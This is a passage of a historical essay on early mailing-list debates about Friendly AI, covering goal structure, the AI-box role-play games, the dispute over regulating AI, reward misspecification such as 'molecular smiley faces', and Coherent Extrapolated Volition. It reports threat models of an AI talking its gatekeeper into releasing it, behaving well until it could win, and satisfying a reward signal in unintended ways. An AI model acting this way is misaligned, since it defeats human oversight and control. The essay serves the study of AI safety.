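Two days later a subscriber who posted as Zero Powers asked the list why a superintelligence would want to be friendly. He could see why people would want that, but when he imagined being such a mind, he thought he would find lesser intelligences unworthy of his time and resent their attempts to make him work on their "puny, little problems". He expected a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, and was not afraid of a malignant one like the AI in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

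Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers had described how a human would feel. People had evolved to put themselves first and to notice when they were being exploited, because both traits had helped their ancestors, but an engineered mind need not have either. If all ultimate goals were arbitrary, which seemed to him "the default scenario", the superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

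This was a surprisingly relaxed answer. Finney reached a similar conclusion more carefully. Finney wrote that a program would start as a smart coding aid, then become as smart as a very dumb human, an ordinary human and a human genius before it became a superintelligence. In the early stages somebody would have to direct it, because it could not choose its own goals any more than EURISKO or Cyc could. Its makers would have to design in the ability to decide what to work on, since that ability would not simply appear later.

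Finney also thought that the idea of a system that "chooses its own goals" was contradictory. To choose, a mind must rank the options, and to rank them it must already have goals. He compared choosing one's own goals to proving one's own axioms. He could see how to build a computer that did what it was told, but not what anyone would replace that obedience with after switching it off. Yudkowsky agreed, provided none of the stages went by too fast, and asked, "Then there's no problem, is there?"

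Finney had shown that a machine's first goals come from its makers, but it does not follow that the makers will choose well or write down what they meant. Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge had the same gap.

#### Gratitude, curiosity and the jar

A subscriber called xgl had already said that a mind without parents, siblings or competitors would probably feel nothing like gratitude. Mike Lorrey disagreed. He argued that a machine made by humans was also a product of millions of years of evolution. He expected it to understand that it owed its existence to its creators and still needed their help. It would learn the principles of the market and offer to solve people's problems in return for more processing power and autonomy. He thought that minds that behaved like psychopaths were malfunctioning and would be put down under proper oversight.

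The market part of Lorrey's argument is in the spirit of the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky attacked it at every step. He answered that although evolved creatures would create the machine, this was no reason to assume it would behave like them. Lorrey had not explained where its desire for independence would come from. Yudkowsky also argued that oversight could work only if the overseer was more intelligent than the AI. Nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", so such decisions had to be made before the AI became superintelligent.

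Lorrey then argued from curiosity. Humans, apes and dolphins all had it, and he assumed that any higher intelligence would too. He thought the machine would eventually reach the limits of the "jar" its makers had developed it in, and would want to get out. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lorrey's examples were all evolved animals. Lorrey had also supposed that people would not allow the machine much physical power. Yudkowsky replied that it had some as soon as one bit of information left the computer. Even a line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory was enough, because the people reading it were part of the world the machine could act on. Lorrey protested that this was like putting a toddler in charge of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered, "Mikey, we don't have a choice".

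Vinge had made the same objection to confinement in 1993 and concluded that people would lose control, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that they should not try to keep it. He regarded "control" as a mistaken idea borrowed from slavery, where a master has to restrain someone who already wants something else. He thought an AI would want only what its makers had caused it to want, so they should build it as a friend that would correct their mistakes. He also held that one does not do research into safety but "gets it right the first time."

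When Lorrey asked about the changes the machine would make to its own program, Yudkowsky said that a smart enough AI would make no mistakes, and that one which wasn't smart enough should realise this and help its makers add safeguards. Zero Powers thought this "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'". He also noticed that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to return friendship, despite repeatedly warning people not to predict its behaviour from their own. Yudkowsky denied this, saying that an AI would not reciprocate anything. He argued that programmers who saw it as an adversary would be tempted to deceive it, whereas friendly ones would tell it the truth, and it would then be correct to trust them. He admitted that he was not being clear and said he had no time to do better.

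Lorrey's argument had some merit. He thought programmers would copy the human mind because it was the one design known to work, and a close enough copy might well have curiosity and gratitude. Yudkowsky conceded that he also took a lot from the human mind, though not blindly. His reply is strong against anyone who assumes a machine would have human motives without explaining how it would get them, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't have them.

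#### Supergoals and subgoals

On 6 September another subscriber, Jason Joel Thompson, asked whether a superior intelligence would, almost by definition, find a way around whatever limited it. Yudkowsky told him that he was confusing supergoals with subgoals. A machine pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only while it expects that subgoal to help achieve the supergoal. He said that past a certain level of intelligence, programmers could set a machine's supergoals but not its subgoals.

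If an AI's supergoal is to be friendly to humans, more computing power gives it a better means of being friendly. It has no reason to remove the supergoal, because it has no other end that the supergoal obstructs. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to curiosity when a subscriber named Emlyn asked how it could be a subgoal. He answered that a mind needs curiosity to learn, needs learning to become better at changing the world, and can use that ability to be friendly more efficiently. He rejected Emlyn's suggestion that a mind ought to have several conflicting top-level goals, replying "Quintuple bonus BLEAH!"

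Jon Reeves asked instead why an AI would want to be *un*friendly, given that exterminating several billion people would take considerable time and energy. Yudkowsky said that it would have no such motive, but the danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and would use people "for spare parts". Reeves hoped that it would value diversity, as he believed most thinking beings did. Yudkowsky asked how that value would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code", and said that friendliness would be there because "the programming team put it there".

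This exchange of 7 September comes much closer to the unfriendly-AI claim than his answer to Zero Powers on 5 September. In the earlier answer, a machine without ultimate goals would do what people asked and was more or less safe by default. He now said that an arbitrary program would have no concern for people and would be safe only if its makers deliberately made it so. The two answers are compatible if the first machine has no goal until someone makes a request. But most programs do have a purpose, and a machine is dangerous if its purpose takes no account of people.

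Other subscribers questioned the word "friendly". Andrew Lias asked what it meant, and a subscriber who answered him on 30 September thought it was so loose that it was probably meaningless as a top-level goal, since the machine could not rigorously derive subgoals from it. Another argued that friendliness depended on the observer, just as the Koran, the Bible and *Das Kapital* were each good or evil depending on the reader. If Yudkowsky wanted to impose his own idea on everyone through an AI, this subscriber wrote, he should call it "Eliezer-Friendly". Distinguishing supergoals from subgoals does not answer these objections, because they concern what the supergoal should be. The distinction makes them more serious, because if what matters is that the AI is trying to maximise its top-level goal, as a subscriber wrote in a summary on 1 October, it would pursue a badly defined goal as hard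 as a good one.

Eugene Leitl doubted that anyone would get to choose what AI became. He expected the first AI on a network to spread altered copies of itself faster than people could add computers, so the copies would soon compete for resources. Selection would then shape which copies survived, whatever the first AI's programmers had intended.

#### Whom to persuade

After almost three weeks, Yudkowsky complained that nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals and that everyone was "just playing with words". Samantha Atkins, a subscriber who shared the founders' surname, told him that the leader of the greatest project in human history had to learn very fast how to motivate people. She said he would need others to understand enough to keep him from "getting lynched or shut down".

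Yudkowsky replied on 24 September that he no longer thought of it as the greatest project in history. He expected to spend less on a seed AI than a typical large corporation had spent on the Y2K problem, the fault that threatened older software at the end of 1999. He said that a rather small number of people had to understand, and that most of them would "Get It on the first try". He added that a cynic might say talking to anyone else only raised the chance of a lynching. He wished he knew more about dealing with people but gave it a lower priority than he once had. Samantha Atkins argued the next day that even if most people could not be convinced, those building the machine owed it to them to make sure they were not run over and actually benefited.

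Her objection was practical, but it bears on how the warning spread. Someone who plans to build the machine himself, cheaply and with a few colleagues, has little reason to explain the danger to the public, but if he fears that other people will build it carelessly, he has to reach those people.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave the clearest account of his thinking on 14 September, in a reply to Samantha Atkins. She had criticised his "Sysop", an imagined superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and settle conflicts between the beings in it. She did not see how it could do that without having experienced being human. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could simulate emotions by examining their source code and had no need to feel them. He also said he had been convinced that he needed to drop his other work and write a web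 page specifically about Friendly AI.

He explained how his position had changed since 1998, when he had opposed giving an AI arbitrary goals. He now planned for the AI to find and follow an objective morality if there was one, and otherwise to fall back on default goals from its programmers. xgl had noticed the change a few days before and revised his own summary of the design, writing that the mind would act because something was objectively right "or because it had nothing better to do".

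The first case, in which there was an objective morality, still contained most of the old danger. Yudkowsky had told Zero Powers on 6 September that if such a morality existed, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway", and those suggestions included friendliness. People would then be safe only if the true morality favoured them, a question he had been willing to leave open in 1998. He had moved from one case to two in his own thinking without falling back, so he expected the new design, which followed the same pattern, to be stable.

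Yudkowsky made the most candid statement on 6 November, in a thread that had started as a joke about helping him fulfil his potential. Spike Jones had noticed that Drexler and Ralph Merkle always mentioned safeguards when they spoke about nanotechnology, and he asked what the institute was doing about safety and whether there was an off switch. Yudkowsky answered that he used to be "somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI", mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He said he had got over this and could now phrase everything "strictly in terms of cause and effect".

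His later accounts describe a slower change. On Overcoming Bias in 2008, he called the turning point his "naturalistic awakening", the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines Wiki places it within a longer "coming of age" between 2000 and 2003. In November 2000 he had spoken as though the matter was settled, but the messages from that September support the later accounts, since they show him hedging against his old assumption well before he gave it up.

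He did not give the Extropians much credit or blame. In a December 2004 message to SL4 that is evidently his, he wrote that he thought he would have been just as mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences if people on the Extropians list had not bugged him about it. He blamed his parents and other adults, who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He considered this false of humans, and defending himself against it had set him up to make the opposite error about machines. His recollection four years later is weak evidence of his motives. But the dated messages do show that he chose what to write next in response to questions from the list, even if those questions did not determine his beliefs.

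### Creating Friendly AI

The promised web page grew to nearly the length of a book. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute released on 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, including those perhaps far beyond that level. He ruled out any solution that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would outgrow both, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity".

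The central structure is the one he had defended in the September thread. Friendliness is the only supergoal, and everything else, including self-improvement, gets its value from it. Suppose the AI wants B because it expects B to lead to A. If it learns that B no longer leads to A, or that A is no longer desirable, B loses its value. So an AI that improved itself in order to be friendly would have a reason to stop if the improvement threatened its friendliness.

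Yudkowsky then asked what would count as friendly, and admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. He thought facts could settle some of the disagreement, and imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller can find out which side is safer and direct the cars there, without anyone programming the answer in advance. The example works because the parties share a goal, and he conceded that he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in those terms.

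He also wanted protection against the programmers' own errors. A perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if one programmer had got it wrong, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. If someone later wrote a better book based on an entirely different philosophy, such an AI would redesign itself to follow it. Yudkowsky still trusted a sufficiently good mind to find better values than its makers', as he had in 1998. But he now required the result to match ordinary ideas of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans", and believed that people had to build the mind's good judgment.

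#### The errors of treating AI as human

In a long chapter, Yudkowsky warns against anthropomorphism and uses the headings to continue his argument with Lorrey. In those headings, he writes that selfishness "is an Evolved Trait" and calls political rebellion by an AI an "Absurdity". He thought most stories about AI came from the social instincts of the people telling them. Some writers saw AIs as enemies who might revolt, others as allies who might betray them, and others as comrades, but all of them imagined a relationship between two human wills.

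That criticism removes much of the fear as well as the false comfort. A machine that has no resentment will not rebel against its masters, just as it will not feel grateful to them. Yudkowsky was left with the danger posed by the machine's goals, about which he was more confident than the argument warranted.

Minsky had raised the danger with Yudkowsky the previous autumn, after attending his talk on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired. Minsky said, roughly, that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous unproved statement about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky told the Extropians in October that this was a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal", an elementary confusion, and that he had written Minsky off unless something new came up. But his objection holds only if the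 AI treats solving the conjecture as a subgoal of friendliness. If solving it is the AI's top goal, killing people to do so is consistent with that goal, and Minsky's example illustrates well why friendliness has to be at the top.

Yudkowsky discussed a very similar case in the book, in which a sceptic imagines an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, another open problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system into computing machinery and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story is shocking because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People have a complex faculty for such judgments, and an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises in its design. This reply answers the charge that friendliness cannot be defined in a paragraph, but leaves open the harder problem of how to make a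 machine act on the judgments it understands.

#### Reception and revision

In the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He still wanted superintelligence to be built by people who knew what they were doing. The Singularity Institute had received tax-exempt status that April, and in a notice published by the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he said that it was also beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects.

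In October 2000, Broderick warned that established AI researchers would find the subject premature, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield for breaking the sound barrier. Yudkowsky answered, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..." Drexler later wrote in an endorsement that the institute had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called Webmind, called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, though he had expected a Friendly AI to grow slowly within a human economy.

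Bill Hibbard, who was writing his own book on making AI safe, criticised the proposal's theory of intelligence. In *SIAI critique*, he argued that any adequate model of intelligence would include modelling the world, and that Yudkowsky had to add this requirement to his account of friendliness because his account of intelligence lacked it.

Zero Powers was not satisfied either. In February 2002, almost a year and a half after his first question, he wrote that supergoals and subgoals did not resolve the problem as he understood it. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that they were meant to clarify the question and that the answer needed "a lot more theory". He later gave up the book's account of what Friendliness is, along with the last of his reliance on an objective morality. In a 2004 paper first called *Collective Volition*, he proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they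 knew more and thought faster, and take its goals from that.

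## The SL4 list, 2000–2006: a smaller list where AI danger was the main subject

In February 2000, some months before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky started a new email list and named it SL4, for "Shock Level 4". That was the top of a scale he had drawn up, which ranks people by how strange a future they can hear about and stay calm:

- SL0: the technology of everyday life
- SL1: the technological frontier as magazines describe it, such as virtual reality
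- SL2: interplanetary travel, major genetic engineering and lifespans without a medical limit
- SL3: nanotechnology, uploading, and AI as capable as a human
- SL4: the Singularity, minds far beyond the human, and the end of life in any familiar form

Yudkowsky placed the average science-fiction fan at SL2 and most Extropians at SL3. Anyone could subscribe to SL4, so who joined depended in large part on how people reacted to its name.

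Yudkowsky reminded the Extropians in October 2000 that the scale measured the absence of surprise, after a member suggested that New Agers would score high on it. He said a person at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about SL −3, because pyramids could still impress them. He also admitted that nearly everybody had begun using the levels to describe what fascinated people instead, and said he should probably revise the document to match that usage.

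The Foresight Institute's short notice *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* offered readers a way to find their own level, because lower levels would seem boring and higher ones flaky. It called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas to spread, and suggested rewording Level 4 ideas to make them easier on newcomers. The SL4 list instead gathered people who didn't need those ideas reworded.

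People can be comfortable with an idea without believing it. A commenter on *Shock levels are point estimates*, a later LessWrong post, described himself as a former Singularitarian who could happily discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. He added that the people who consider the higher shock levels more correct are the ones already there. So SL4 could and did include real sceptics, but few of its members found the whole subject absurd, and the unfriendly-AI claim's success on the list was therefore a poor guide to how other people would receive it.

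### Rules and members

In its first weeks the list ran on OneList, a commercial host. In March and April 2000, two subscribers wrote about the dangers of new technology without mentioning what a machine's goals might be. On 12 March one of them, Patrick, forwarded a *Washington Post* story about Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy feared things that copy themselves, such as robots, nanomachines and engineered organisms, and what one crazy person might do with them. Three weeks later Greg A, the head of Fact Technologies, proposed "social automation" of the kind his company was developing as an answer. As a working example, he recommended a telephone service with the secretarial skills of a high-school intern.

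SL4 was a moderated list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians to the list's first live chat, on 9 February, and warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced topics usually preferred to "rehashing the basics". He had not yet decided whether live conversation needed the same moderation as email. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for the occasion, so the quarrel of November 2000 over joining rules had evidently not done lasting harm.

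Many SL4 members were also Extropians, and messages passed between the two lists. In October 2000, someone on SL4 asked Goertzel, the developer of Webmind, whether he worried about runaway AI. A colleague of Yudkowsky's forwarded the exchange to the Extropians list, where a similar argument was going on. Goertzel became one of the most persistent critics on SL4. Samantha Atkins and Mitchell Porter also took part, as did Wei Dai, who had several long exchanges with Yudkowsky. The institute sent its newsletter to the list. *The SIAI Voice* (Singularity Institute, May 2004) announced that Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, would be the institute's Advocacy Director and would explain its mission to a wider audience.

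Bostrom also posted to the list, in October 2004. In the discussion that followed, somebody raised the foundations of morality and law. Michael Wilson replied that after a Singularity legal systems would either be gone or have changed beyond recognition. He called speculation about the law "an SL3- topic", using a scale for sorting readers to dismiss the question. Yet the most serious dispute in the list's history had been about whether the law could make AI safe.

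### The AI-box games

SL4's best-known episode was a game that grew out of the old proposal to confine a superhuman AI. In this version, the AI would be kept on a sealed computer with a text channel to its makers, who would let it out only once it had convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky's standard reply was that the AI would talk them into releasing it, since "Humans are not secure". People usually answered that they could always say no.

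In March 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this by role-play. He would play the AI, and the other person would play the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They would type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand, as firmly as he liked, to refuse. If he was still refusing at the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

Nathan Russell accepted and let the AI out. David McFadzean objected that one such result was not proof, then played for $20 in July and also let the AI out. Yudkowsky (2002) reported both games to the Extropians on 6 July in *AI-Box Experiments*.

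The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set, which he said he had followed voluntarily in both games. The person playing the AI could offer the gatekeeper nothing of value in the real world, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper actually decided to let the AI out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking until the time was up, but he could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. He had the last word in any dispute about the rules, and if he let the AI out, he had to announce it publicly. Neither player could reveal more than the outcome unless both agreed.

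Michael Wiik, an Extropian, called the whole thing ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky answered that people kept saying they could not imagine anything a superhuman AI could say to persuade them against their will, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong". When Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He thought that anyone who read a transcript could say they would not have given in, but that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

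That is a sensible reason if the aim is to unsettle people, but it makes the games much weaker as evidence, because no outsider can judge how seriously a gatekeeper played. As a partial remedy, Finney suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and give him reasons to keep the AI in, so that everyone could see how committed he was. Yudkowsky found this very interesting and promised to propose it next time. Another member, Justin Corwin, played games of his own and shared part of a transcript on SL4.

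In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2008) disclosed three more games, in which his winning streak ended. People had begun to offer him stakes of thousands of dollars, up to $5,000. His earlier policy had been to play only against people who sincerely believed that the AI could never persuade them. These people did not seem to believe that, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose, won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped. He wrote that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

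Yudkowsky won three of the five games. A single honest win is enough to refute the claim that no resolute person could ever be talked round. If a human player can do it, a far more intelligent one presumably could too. But the gatekeepers in the first two games were guarding only ten or twenty dollars. A real gatekeeper would have everything to lose by releasing a hostile machine, although he might also have a great deal to gain by releasing a good one. Yudkowsky's two losses do not show that high stakes protect people, because the last three gatekeepers also held different beliefs from the first two. On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

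The games are even weaker evidence of whether boxes are useful. One gatekeeper who let the AI out still favoured boxes afterwards, as an easy precaution that would work best on machines only modestly cleverer than people. The opposing argument is that the risk grows with repetition. If an AI had just a 1 percent chance of persuading its guard in any one conversation, it would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent conversations. A box might therefore be worth having for a while and still be bad to rely on.

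The games succeeded as publicity. Strangers discussed them on Something Awful, a humour forum whose members had no stake in the Singularity. One wrote that he could have typed "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Another suspected that the tests were faked or that Yudkowsky was an evil genius. A reader of the 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible* commented that halfway through he had decided to bet $2,000 against $100 that he could keep the AI in. The secrecy that spoiled the games as evidence probably helped the story spread, since readers knew only the result.

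### Who should make AI safe?

The longest dispute on SL4 began on 9 May 2003. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, agreed with the Singularity Institute that superhuman AI was very dangerous and that its safety depended on its values, but disagreed about where bad values would come from. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to leave politics out.

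*Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard thought this was naive about who would be in charge. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' five-thousand-dollar desktop machines. A corporation would give its AI the goal of profit, and a government would want political and military power. An idealistic researcher might have the crucial idea, but a company could buy it or a government could seize it, as the American government had done with research on codes in the 1970s. He argued that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to build AIs that served everyone, and that it would need an agency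 to inspect them.

His second complaint was that the institute's guidelines used the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken" to describe how an AI should correct its goals, without rigorously defining those words. An organisation with selfish aims could define them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky answered within hours. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and "The problem is people doing it by accident." He was not much afraid that a greedy corporation would take over the world with an obedient AI. He thought anyone with that aim lacked the understanding to make an AI obey, and if such people had enough computing power to produce one by brute force, they would destroy themselves along with everyone else. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values, he argued, could just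 as easily give it values that represented the whole species.

He conceded the complaint about wording. *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", and he was alarmed that he did not yet have the full specification. But he saw no chance of enforcing Friendliness on builders who opposed it, since even teaching it to willing ones would be hard. He could imagine simple rules that would keep even an ignorant developer safe, but said he could not currently write them.

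In the same message he listed and rejected six assumptions that he saw in Hibbard's argument. They included the claims that AIs are tools that amplify their users' aims, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, that AI morality is an easy problem, and that government workers can tell whether a design is safe by looking at it. He wrote that he was concerned with "FOOMgoing AIs", which improve themselves in a hard takeoff, and that he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics if Hibbard meant something less.

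Hibbard denied holding several of the six. He said he had never claimed that building a safe AI or regulating one would be easy. But he pointed out that officials already inspected nuclear plants, and that the United States stopped building them when the public came to doubt their safety. He accepted that politics could not guarantee safe AI, but thought that without politics "unsafe AI is a sure thing."

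#### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May, after two weeks of argument, Goertzel suggested that the two sides were expecting different events. Some members thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, in which one system built on a radical insight rapidly improves itself. Others expected a soft takeoff, which would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review. Hibbard was exploring the safeguards available in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

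Hibbard replied three days later and largely accepted this. He expected the first truly intelligent machines to take decades, and the Singularity to take years or decades more. One reason was what he called the grounding problem, that a program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought no research at the time was making real progress on this. Another was that humans need decades of experience to develop good judgment, and a greater mind might need more. He also agreed that regulation would be irrelevant if the Singularity came too fast for the public to react.

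If there was time, he saw three possible policies. The first was to prohibit dangerous technologies such as AI, as Joy had wanted, but he thought people would want the benefits and outlaws would build it anyway. The second was to leave AI unregulated, which he considered politically impossible once machines began to frighten people, and almost certainly unsafe. The third was regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives. He did not want it yet, because it would only hinder research while researchers had nothing close to real intelligence.

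Hibbard answered the objections that list members had raised. Some said officials were too stupid to understand the designs. He pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project and said the burden would be on designers to satisfy the regulators. Another objection was that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network traffic, while the federal government, whose budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, could finance a safe project of its own. He found the possibility of unregulated AI in other countries "disturbing", but wrote that democracies were richer and so might develop AI first. He hoped that countries would be cooperating more by then.

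Goertzel's distinction explains this part of the quarrel well, because an inspector needs something to inspect and time to act. But two of Yudkowsky's six points, that values are hard to specify and that officials could not recognise safe ones, would still apply even if AI took fifty years to arrive. Goertzel continued to regard speed as important. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he listed a probable hard takeoff among the premises of the institute's argument. He granted that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but said that he did not.

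The argument grew angrier toward the end of May. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. In a note to his critique, Hibbard later wrote that the institute's contempt for the general public reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. His objection also showed a limit on how far the warning could spread. If only a handful of exceptional programmers could make AI safe, a citizen or legislator who became convinced of the danger could do little except send them money.

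### Smiles, mannequins and tanks

Hibbard also proposed a way to design the machine itself. He thought intelligence was fundamentally reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and repeats those that earn it a reward, so the reward had to be right. In a 2001 paper in a computer-graphics journal, he suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their innate emotion. The more intelligent machines would get a positive signal when people were happy and a negative one when people were unhappy.

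He expected such a machine to develop as a child does. On Mother's Day 2003, he wrote that a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and that as its mind grows, it connects these simple values to a rich understanding of her. Similarly, an AI would start with smiles and develop a model of what makes people happy in the long run.

Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that a euphoria-producing drug would satisfy the signal as Hibbard had defined it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

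Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind has a model of the world, which would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values defined by something a machine can sense, and that the institute avoided the problem only by leaving its own values undefined.

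The two men took it up again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on catastrophic risks. In it he quoted the 2001 paper and then told a well-known story about the US Army, which may be a legend. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seems to work, but they discover that it has learned to recognise the weather, because the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Yudkowsky then asked whether a superintelligence built on Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

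Hibbard protested that he had never proposed a network like the army's, and that a superintelligence would not be fooled by something that would not fool a human. Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, would have made the same "mistake", which is foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. He wrote that an AI does not review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code". He admitted that for some years he too had judged how stupid a machine was by how far its behavior was from what he wanted.

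He made the point more exactly in the exchange that Hibbard posted on 15 June. Telling two things apart is easy, since it takes only the information in the things themselves. Classifying them as a person would takes more. He imagined a training set with three human smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later the grown machine meets two new human smiles and three tiny smiley faces, among galaxies and nanofactories. At least two rules fit everything it was taught:

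- plus means a smiling human
- plus means anything shaped like a smile

The machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person, but it cannot determine from the new examples which rule its teachers meant. More computing power does not supply the missing information.

Hibbard answered that people widely agree about what counts as a human, and that a machine could learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had proposed something like this in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's model of humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and another would learn how to make those people happy. He now repudiated the hard-wired version. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the new machine could fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

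Hibbard then told him that if reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, the machine would be no threat, and if it could, the machine would be intelligent enough to tell a human from a smiley face. He said it was inconsistent to assume that a system could be clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell the difference.

This holds only if a machine that understands human categories is also governed by them. A machine might predict exactly what people would call happiness and still pursue whatever its training had actually attached to the reward. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point, but he had shown only that the training could go wrong, and Hibbard was right to complain that he offered examples where he needed a general proof.

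Takeoff speed matters here too, though less than it does for regulation. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to mark them as wrong, and by the time it can make them it is too powerful to correct. If its powers grew slowly, people might catch a series of smaller errors first. His 2003 warning would still apply, because a machine that knows it would lose a fight has a reason to behave well until it would win.

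Yudkowsky told Hibbard that others had made the same supposed mistake. The editors had asked for named opponents, and Hibbard had published the argument in a peer-reviewed journal, while most of the others had made it only in conversation or quick emails. Hibbard asked him to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky said that it had no paragraph as clear to an outsider, kept the old quotation, and offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply. He was equally critical of his own earlier work, and could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct. In 2008 he returned to the smiley faces in "Magical Categories", an essay on Overcoming Bias.

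### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004, Yudkowsky had a different account of what Friendliness was. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote with some self-mockery that the text was current as of May and should not become badly obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and he added in a note that it took two days.

Yudkowsky started by distinguishing what a person chooses from what the person wants. Suppose someone wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense that person wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky called this sense the person's "volition". Finding it requires extrapolation, which means working out what the person would choose with better information. He proposed that an AI do this for all of humanity. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes the formula, which also supposes that people thought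 faster and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI would then act only on the wishes that converged.

The proposal was partly an answer to Hibbard's political question. Yudkowsky had told him in 2003 that it would be as unfair for one civilisation to set morality for the next billion years as for one individual to do so. If the AI took its goals from what everybody would think after growing wiser, the programmers' own opinions would matter much less, and nobody would have a reason to fight over the programming.

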